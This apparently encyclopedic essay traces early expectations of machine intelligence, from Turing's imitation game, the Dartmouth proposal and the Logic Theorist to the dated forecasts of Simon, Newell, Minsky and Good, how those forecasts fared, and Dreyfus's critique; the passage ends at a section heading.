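# Early expectations of machine intelligence and the limits of intelligence

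## What the first researchers were trying to build

Artificial intelligence is research that tries to make machines do work that takes intelligence when people do it. The name dates from 1955, when general-purpose electronic computers were only a few years old. From the late 1940s to the 1980s, scientists who worked with computers and journalists who wrote about them often predicted when machines would think, how well they would think and what faults they would have. Many of these predictions rested on a view of human intelligence. Some people held that it is slow, forgetful and biased. Others thought that it is simple enough to copy, or that any intelligence would have the same faults.

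The field's largest aim is now called human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it (exact definitions vary). Nobody in the 1950s had anything close. The programs of the time played draughts, proved theorems in elementary logic, or learned which imaginary shop stocked which goods. The early forecasts were about how fast, and by what route, researchers could get from programs like these to human-level machine intelligence.

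### Turing's game

By 1949, Edmund Berkeley had published a definition of a thinking machine broad enough to include every computer. In *Giant Brains*, the first popular book on computers, the former insurance executive counted anything as a mechanical brain if it could handle information, move it from one part of itself to another and flexibly control the order of its operations. His readers could build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of homemade paper-tape readers, according to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of the field.

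The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), set a much harder standard. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, since settling it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part and the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine, which is roughly what people now call the Turing test.

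Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest, and conversation lets the interrogator bring in almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the reply to the sum is 105,621, but the correct figure is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it fits the game, because a machine that was too good at arithmetic would be easy to tell from a person.

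Losing the imitation game would show little about whether a machine is intelligent, though playing it well would count as evidence that it is. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs so much from what people do that the machine would lose. He called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well.

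Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 could play it. He relied on the mathematical result that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. An engineer can therefore write a new program for the same computer instead of building a new kind of machine for each task.

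Turing thought that writing that program was most of the problem. He guessed that a machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits to play the game satisfactorily. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at this rate sixty people might write that much in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it through rewards, punishments and instructions in a simple language. He had tried to teach one such machine, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

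Two researchers at Cambridge soon interpreted Turing's game differently. Maurice Wilkes, whose group had built the EDSAC computer there, argued in 1951 that to imitate human behaviour a machine would need a general learning program, able to learn any subject its programmer chose, and that this was a very distant goal. Anthony Oettinger wrote the shopping program for EDSAC. It searched simulated shops at random for an article, recorded which shop had it, and went straight there the next time. Oettinger thought such programs could pass restricted versions of the game, each confined to one well-defined task. According to Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, the restricted reading later became the more common one among AI researchers, though Wilkes's was probably closer to what Turing had in mind. The restricted reading is also much easier to satisfy, and a claim of success on one reading can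 be mistaken for a claim of success on the other.

### The Dartmouth proposal

Artificial intelligence got its name from a funding proposal. On 31 August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to pay for a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten people to work for two months. The four defined their problem by its results, much as Turing had. They wanted a machine to behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving" (quoted in Cordeschi).

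The first researchers conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They listed seven topics to study, including language use, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, machines that improve themselves, and the role of chance in creative thought. They expected a significant advance on one or more of these problems if a well-chosen group worked together for a summer. This was optimistic, but they did not promise to build a thinking machine in that time.

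McCarthy and colleagues granted in the document that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain, but they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the main problem was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Turing had said nearly the same five years earlier, though his own figures are hard to reconcile with this. The Manchester computer he used as his example could store about 165,000 binary digits, roughly a six-thousandth of the billion he allowed for the imitation game. Rochester's IBM 701 had a memory of 73,728 bits, according to *AI prediction case study 1*, an online essay based on a paper that Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Anyone who thought such a machine was nearly big enough also had to think that most of what the brain does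 is unnecessary for intelligence. As the essay points out, it was not obvious in 1955 whether that assumption was right.

The essay also gives a plausible reason for the group's confidence. The researchers had spent years making simple models of complicated problems and using those models to build useful machines, and intelligence looked to them like another problem of that sort.

### Why trying everything fails

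One of the seven topics was how much work a calculation takes. If a machine can check whether an answer to a problem is right, it can solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order. McCarthy and colleagues dismissed this method as inefficient. In chess, for example, there are too many possible sequences of moves to try them all.

Suppose, as a round figure, that a player has 35 legal moves at every turn. A program that wants to look one turn ahead has 35 positions to examine. Each of those allows 35 replies, so two turns ahead there are 35 × 35, and n turns ahead there are about 35ⁿ:

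- n = 2: 35² = 1,225 positions
- n = 4: 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions
- n = 6: 35⁶ = 1,838,265,625 positions

A machine that examined a million positions a second would finish the six-turn search in about half an hour. An eight-turn search would take it 26 days. Researchers call this growth a combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware helps little because each extra turn multiplies the work by 35.

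A program can shorten the search with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that leaves most of the possibilities unexamined. If a rule picks out the three most promising moves at every turn, the six-turn search shrinks from 1.8 billion positions to 3⁶, or 729. The rule can fail, since the winning move may be among the 32 it discards. Shannon had accepted that risk in a 1950 article on chess programming. He wrote that problems like these call for something like judgement and a good deal of trial and error, and that their solutions vary in quality, so a machine may be worth having even if it does not always find the best one.

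Proofs branch like chess games. At each step the rules of logic allow a very large number of moves, all valid but nearly all useless. Turing remarked that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one.

### The Logic Theorist

The first program built around this idea came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who worked together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. They began with chess, turned to geometry in October 1955, and then moved to symbolic logic because it did not require diagrams. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs of theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

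It worked backwards from the statement that it had to prove:

1. It compared the statement with the axioms and earlier theorems, and tried to turn one of them into the statement by replacing its variables.
2. If that failed, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies the statement". Proving A would then be enough, so A became a new and, with luck, easier problem.
3. It also tried to build a chain. To prove "p implies r" from a known theorem "p implies q", it set itself the problem "q implies r", or did the same from the other end.
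4. It went back to the first step with each new problem, until one of them matched something known or the program reached its limit on effort.

Substituting p for q in the axiom "q implies (p or q)" proves theorem 2.07, "p implies (p or p)", in one step. Theorem 2.55 takes more work. It is "not-p implies X", where X stands for "(p or q) implies q". Substituting X for q in an earlier theorem, 2.53, "(p or q) implies (not-p implies q)", gives "(p or X) implies (not-p implies X)". The second half is theorem 2.55, so only "p or X" still needs to be proved, and that is theorem 2.25. A 1963 version of the program found this proof after generating three subproblems.

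The program's heuristics narrowed its search. It considered only steps that fitted the problem in hand, rather than deriving consequences from the axioms in the hope of reaching the theorem, and it gave up after a set amount of work. It therefore missed some proofs. Theorem 2.13 follows quickly from the two theorems just before it, yet Newell, Shaw and Simon explained that their program could not prove it at all, because none of its methods made the kind of step required.

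In January 1956 Simon told a class that "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The machine was a program that no computer had yet run. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) recounts that Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its instructions by hand. Newell and Simon took the program to the Dartmouth meeting that summer, and a computer called the JOHNNIAC produced its first proof in August. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) later reported the widely quoted result that the JOHNNIAC version proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. For a later theorem, 2.85, the program found a shorter proof than the book's, which delighted Russell when Simon showed it to him.

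Moews has now tested the earlier, hand-run program as well. He typed in the published 1956 code, wrote an interpreter for it and ran it on the same 52 theorems. He first had to fix a routine that looped forever and rewrite parts of another. The repaired program proved 40 of the theorems, which largely confirms Newell and Simon's prediction, based on their hand simulations, that it would prove theorems from this chapter. The program could use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove, which raised all these scores.

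Newell and Simon wanted the Logic Theorist to do more than prove theorems. In their 1956 report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, they stressed that its heuristics resembled those that researchers had observed in human problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated a program as a theory of behaviour, precise enough to predict what a person will do in a given situation. Work on proving theorems soon separated from this aim of explaining human thought. Wang (1960) compared his results on the Logic Theorist's 52 theorems and claimed specific advances with a different approach. According to Communications of the ACM, later theorem provers far outdid the Logic Theorist with techniques that made no claim to mirror human thought, so their success neither supported nor refuted the theory of human thinking behind it.

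### Three kinds of remark

The documents of these years contain at least three kinds of statement about machines and minds, and later debate often runs them together.

A dated forecast names a year or a span of years, so people can check it when that time has passed. Turing made one when he wrote that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The Dartmouth proposal came close to a dated forecast when it said that a significant advance could be made in a single summer. But nobody had defined what would count as significant, so it is hard to say whether that summer produced such an advance.

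The Dartmouth conjecture is a claim that something is possible in principle. It has no deadline, so delay cannot refute it, and a person can accept it while expecting the work to take five hundred years. A working machine would confirm it. Without one, the argument has to be about whether some feature of intelligence cannot be described precisely.

Other claims were about what human intelligence does badly. Turing observed that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". One can test this claim about people by timing them as they do sums and checking their answers. *AI prediction case study 1* counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions into timelines, scenarios, plans and general claims about the field. It classes the Dartmouth proposal as a plan. Turing's remark would not fit any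 of these categories because it is not about what machines will do.

Problems arise when people use a remark of one kind to support a claim of another. People's slowness at arithmetic makes it likely that machines will soon outthink them only if the rest of thinking resembles arithmetic and somebody will write the program in time. Likewise, a missed date is evidence that the forecaster misjudged the timing, but it doesn't settle whether the predicted achievement is possible. Most of the early remarks about machine intelligence are now between forty and eighty years old, and people still quote them, usually to support a view about current systems.

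## The view that machines would match people within a generation

Between 1957 and 1970, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and the British mathematician I. J. Good published forecasts that machines would match or overtake people, usually within about a generation. Turing had made a narrower forecast in 1950. Nearly all the dates have passed, and most of the forecasts failed. But the optimists had real evidence, and a sensible person could have found it persuasive in 1957.

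### Why they expected it soon

Simon and Newell made the fullest case for this view in a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 to specialists in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan activities such as factory production. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the lecture at length. Simon and Newell called a problem well structured if people can state it in numbers, say exactly what they want, and calculate the answer by a practical method. Other problems are ill structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy faces an ill-structured problem because she is looking for words, and so does anyone trying to improve an education system, because nobody can say exactly what makes one good. Simon and Newell thought that most of an organisation's important decisions are ill structured, and that managers made them by judgement and intuition because they had nothing better.

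Simon and Newell then claimed that judgement and intuition were ceasing to be mysterious. People work through ill-structured problems with heuristics, and the Logic Theorist had found its proofs in the same way. Simon and Newell believed they had the beginnings of a theory that explained human thinking and would also run on a computer. If so, a manager's hunch and a proof in logic came from the same kind of thinking applied to different subjects, and the remaining work was to find the heuristics for each new subject.

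They could point to a handful of other programs. One learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer from the customer's specifications. One played a fair game of draughts, several played rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of the sixteenth-century composer Palestrina. A judge whom Simon considered competent found the music "aesthetically interesting". Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few", but they covered seeing, designing, composing and proving, which have little in common except that people need intelligence to do them.

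The human mind also looked small. Turing cited estimates that the brain stored between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower end and supposed that most of this storage held visual impressions. He therefore thought a billion digits would be enough for the imitation game, which he put at half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Simon's theory of human choice, bounded rationality, fitted this picture because it starts from the limits on people's time, memory and computing power. Nobody knew how people think, but most researchers considered this a minor problem that they would overcome within years, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts for the Open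 Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. He concluded in 1962 that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. His argument is a problem for the other optimists. A lizard can't play draughts, so the people who wrote draughts programs may have skipped the part that Good considered hardest.

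Many of the first researchers also believed that chess contained the core of intellect. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that these researchers expected a few great principles to underlie all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other subjects. Chess was convenient because it has exact rules and a clear result but still calls for judgement. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also mentioned the obvious objection that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play chess badly. Turing had been less sure where to begin, and suggested trying both chess and teaching English to a machine equipped with the best sense organs money could buy.

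The pace of the work also encouraged this view. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said that the IBM 704 was solving problems about ten times as difficult as those it had solved two or three years before. The hardware was the same, so the gain had come from better programs. This was the trend that mattered to anyone who agreed with Turing and the Dartmouth group that programming was the main obstacle. Minsky doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone of 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

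These arguments supported one another, and together they made a respectable case. But they all depended on the assumption that methods that worked on small problems would also work on large ones, and in 1957 nobody had tried enough large problems to know whether that was true.

### Turing's two estimates

Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 required little of the machine. The average interrogator was to be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after a five-minute conversation, so the machine only had to keep the interrogator within 20 percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

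Turing's forecast for 2000 set a lower standard than his test. Jack Copeland, who edited the 2004 edition of Turing's paper, points out that to pass the test, a machine must fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. If men fooled interrogators in 45 per cent of games and a machine fooled them in 30 per cent, the machine would fulfil the forecast but fail the test.

Turing gave a much longer estimate in January 1952, during a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance of passing his test with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who studied the scripts, reports this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and calls it a myth that Turing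 expected a machine to pass around the beginning of this century.

The two estimates are compatible, because the first is for a five-minute test in which the machine may be detected fairly often, while the second is for a test in which the interrogator may ask anything. Turing may also have become more cautious. In 1950 he thought that machines were probably already fast enough. In 1952, when Newman remarked that the Manchester computer could work out chess completely if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". The claim that Turing expected a thinking machine by 2000 leaves out his later estimate.

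In his 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

Simon and Newell ended their 1957 lecture with four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
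2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about the features of such programs.

Conversable Economist quotes the last item only as far as "qualitative statements", and in that form it could hardly be wrong. The published lecture includes the rest of the phrase.

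None of the four predictions is a forecast of human-level machine intelligence. Simon and Newell came closest to one when they said that machines' abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. They gave no year, so the remark can't be right or wrong by any particular date. Muehlhauser thinks it sounds like a forecast for the next few decades, especially next to the ten-year predictions, but he also finds its meaning unclear.

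In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this sentence alone, but it comes from a passage about jobs, in which Simon uses the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage to explain how people and machines would divide the work.

To illustrate the doctrine, suppose that in an hour a machine can either draft 20 letters or settle 2 complaints, and a person can either draft 2 letters or settle 1 complaint. The machine is better at both jobs. But each complaint it settles takes time in which it could have drafted 10 letters, while the person gives up only 2 letters per complaint. As long as machine hours are limited, the firm does better to put the machine on letters and leave complaints to the person.

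Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that involves handling rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. He expected the same of some problem solving that doesn't follow a set programme and some services that require meeting face to face. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of the work of maintaining the system that did it. This picture of 1980 is rather mild, though it comes from the same page as the famous sentence.

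Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence. That seems half right. The passage does rule out the common reading that Simon predicted machines would take everyone's job, and his list of exceptions suggests that he expected machines to be relatively poor at some things. But comparative advantage can apply even when machines can do every job, and in the example the machine beats the person at both. Simon also separated the two claims, beginning one sentence with "technologically" and the next with "economically". He still said that by 1980 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and that was wrong.

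Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Because he said "may", the remark is consistent with almost any outcome. In 1967 he was bolder and wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means 1992 to 1997. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed to him a still shorter forecast of three to eight years, but he denied having made it.

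### Good's moving date

Good revised his estimate several times, and Muehlhauser collects four versions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. People tend to omit his condition that the guess applied only if such a machine was built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He expected the machine, which might cost $100 million, to design better ones and so set off what he later named an intelligence explosion.

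In 1962 I. J. Good estimated that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected that machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

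Good's predictions aren't all directly comparable, because a useful artificial brain is a lesser achievement than a machine that outthinks everyone. The 1962 and 1970 predictions can be compared more fairly, since the 1962 one already involved machines taking on the hardest problems in science. In those eight years, the predicted date moved sixteen years later. Good did at least revise his predictions in public and give ranges, which most of his contemporaries didn't.

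### How many people agreed

Some people who heard the optimists in person were not persuaded. At the 1961 panel, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of existing programs. John McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because he was treating existing machines as if they would never improve. Pierce answered that he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet, without setting a date, that the IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

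Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, was at the same panel and thought Pierce's position very sound. In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He planned for about fifteen years in which people and computers would work as partners, but acknowledged that this period might last ten years or five hundred.

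Muehlhauser also found that the vast majority of early publications on AI contain no estimate of how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress may have seen little reason to say so. The famous forecasts therefore come from the few people who chose to make them, and how often they are quoted does not show how many researchers agreed with them.

The first survey of experts dates from 1972. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or close to machine intelligence, how long it would take to build computers with intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent said 20 years or less, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

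*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives different figures for the same survey: 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent for 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. These add up to 62, so they look like numbers of people rather than percentages. If so, 18 of 62 people, or 29 per cent, chose 20 years or less, 31 per cent chose 50 and 40 per cent chose more than 50, which nearly matches the other version.

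In 1972 the typical respondent expected human-level machine intelligence between 1992 and 2022. Nearly three quarters thought it would take more than 20 years, well beyond the dates Good gave in 1962 and Simon gave in 1960. Most still expected it within 50 years, roughly a working lifetime. Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

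The survey is limited evidence about the earlier period. It came sixteen years after Dartmouth, when many researchers had already run into trouble, and Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident people were. No comparable poll from 1957 or 1961 exists to show whether researchers had become less optimistic.

### Chess, theorems and music

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, forty years after the lecture and thirty after the deadline. Read strictly, the prediction still wasn't fulfilled, because Deep Blue never held the title, but few people would read it that way. Computers have since become far stronger than any human player.

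Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov weakened the argument behind the forecast more than the forecast itself. The machine won largely by examining an enormous number of positions on hardware built for chess, and it could do nothing else. If chess had contained the core of intellect, a machine that beat Kasparov should have been close to general intelligence.

The prediction about mathematics is harder to judge, because Simon and Newell didn't define "important" and predicted that a computer would discover a theorem as well as prove it. The Logic Theorist found a new, short proof of theorem 2.85, which was already known. A clearer success came in 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s, although people had supplied the conjecture. Language models now write proofs of open problems too, but such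 a proof can't count as a success until an outside mathematician or a proof-checking program confirms it, and it would still come more than half a century later than predicted.

Simon could already cite one favourable judge of computer music in 1957, but he didn't say how many critics had to agree or how much aesthetic value counted as "considerable". Some listeners have admired later computer compositions and others have dismissed them, so the prediction about music can't be clearly judged right or wrong. The prediction about psychology was clearly wrong, because most psychologists in 1967 did not write their theories as programs or as statements about programs, and most still don't.

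### Recent Turing tests

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of its judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. That is nominally above the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Proudfoot denies in IEEE Spectrum that it passed Turing's test, and she is right, since nobody had shown that it fooled judges as often as a human impostor would. Whether it met the forecast is less clear. One small event is weak evidence about an average interrogator, and the pose gave judges a reason to excuse many bad answers, although Turing had allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks".

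Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since run larger experiments with language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a set-up in which a judge chats by text with two hidden participants at once, one of them a machine. In the version that Jones and Bergen released in 2025, the conversations lasted five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. They were right in the other 27 per cent, far below the 70 per cent maximum that Turing predicted. A peer-reviewed version followed in 2026.

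This comfortably meets the conversational part of Turing's forecast, about 25 years late. His guess about storage was much too low. A language model with 400 billion adjustable numbers, each stored as 16 binary digits, takes up 6.4 trillion digits, about 6,400 times the billion he guessed.

Longer games have given conflicting results. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They set no time limit and used a man imitating a woman as the benchmark. Only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They call it premature to claim that a model has passed the test.

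Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit. They ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, and had preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the model. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is what guessing would produce.

In 23 rounds, the Finnish judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model wrote casual Finnish better than they thought a machine could.

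The two studies differ in their models, languages and judges, so the disagreement may partly reflect how much the models improved in between. The Finnish sample is also small. Its 33 decided verdicts are compatible with a true rate of correct identification from about 35 to 68 per cent, so a modest ability to spot the machine could have gone undetected. The experimenters told the model the length of the human's answer and asked it to match, which may have helped it. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they can't tell how much.

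If other researchers repeat the Finnish result with determined and experienced judges, Turing's 1952 estimate will have been too long. It would be the only forecast in the table below that expected progress to be slower than it was.

| Forecast | Due | What has happened by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, with about a billion digits of storage | About 2000 | Eugene Goostman's 2014 result is disputed; in Jones and Bergen's games judges did worse than chance against GPT-4.5 | Missed; conversational part met about 25 years late, with far more storage |
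| Turing, 1950: people speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | End of the century | Many people talk this way, but others still object | Missed if taken literally; disputed |
| Turing, 1952: no machine stands a chance with no questions barred | Not before 2052 | Temtsin and colleagues: judges nearly always right. Segersven and Henttonen: judges at chance | Open; results conflict, and the Finnish one awaits independent replication |
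| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | McCune's program settled an open conjecture in 1996; language models now write proofs, some of them not yet independently checked | Missed; date of first success disputed |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept computer music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Opinions differ, and the forecast sets no threshold | Disputed |
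| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Most are neither | Missed |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 | No such machine in that period | Missed |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | No such machines in 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence within "our lifetime" | 2016 for Minsky himself; later for younger listeners | No such machine by 2016 | Too hedged to score firmly |
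| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | None | Missed |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more probable than not | End of the century | None by then | The likelier outcome, on his view, did not occur |
| Minsky, 1967: artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | Strong programs in narrow fields only | Missed |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | None by then | Missed |
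| 1972 survey: 27% expect adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and a further 32% within 50 | 1992 and 2022 | None by 1992; none generally accepted by 2022 | First group wrong; second group wrong on the usual view |

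## The view that the early programs were not a start on human thinking

Some critics held that programs such as the Logic Theorist did something different in kind from most human thinking, so years of improving them would not lead to human-level machine intelligence. They thought the optimists who expected otherwise had made a worse mistake than setting their dates too early.

### Taube and Gödel's theorem

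Mortimer Taube, an American specialist in information retrieval, attacked the field in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. One of his arguments used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is free of contradictions and rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Taube concluded that mathematics is more than following formal rules, and that a machine confined to such rules cannot do what a mathematician does.

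The theorem does limit every machine of that kind, but Taube also needed to show that people escape the limit. A mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true only if she knows that the axioms don't contradict one another, and nobody could be sure of that for a set of rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. Turing had remarked in 1950 that people assert without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. By a related theorem, no program can decide, for every statement of standard logic, whether it is valid. The mathematician Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, added that people can't do so either. Besides, a limit on what a machine can prove in arithmetic doesn't show how well it can play chess or translate Russian.

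### Success, then stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, started from what the programs had done. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, which hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described one area after another in which a dramatic early success was followed by unexpected difficulties.

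In 1956, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a more elaborate program in 1958, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. As far as Dreyfus could see, the only improvement in nine years was that machines now played on a full-sized board, though they played badly.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved some school theorems in 1959. The next year Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby praised one of the program's proofs as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

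Anthony Oettinger, who had written the shopping program at Cambridge, built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954. Over the next ten years, American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook grim for anyone who still hoped for fully automatic, high-quality translation. Forecasts for machines that could read print also slipped. In 1957 one researcher expected that in about two years a device would be able to take in a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates known to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel put a versatile print reader five years away. In 1963 Oettinger expected that, for the foreseeable future, machines would read only very uniform material, such as typescript.

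### The man in the tree

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first big anthology, defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon, even though no tree is tall enough to reach it. He added that alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that this success encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Physicists eventually made gold, but only after giving up alchemy and learning to work on the atomic nucleus.

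Later writers named this mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step of a continuous path to general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since applied the same argument to modern AI. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't prove that a particular path is a dead end, though. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred metres, but they were a start on crossing the Atlantic. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason to think that the early programs were more like the tree than the aeroplane, and he pointed to three human abilities that he thought the programs lacked.

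### Seeing what matters

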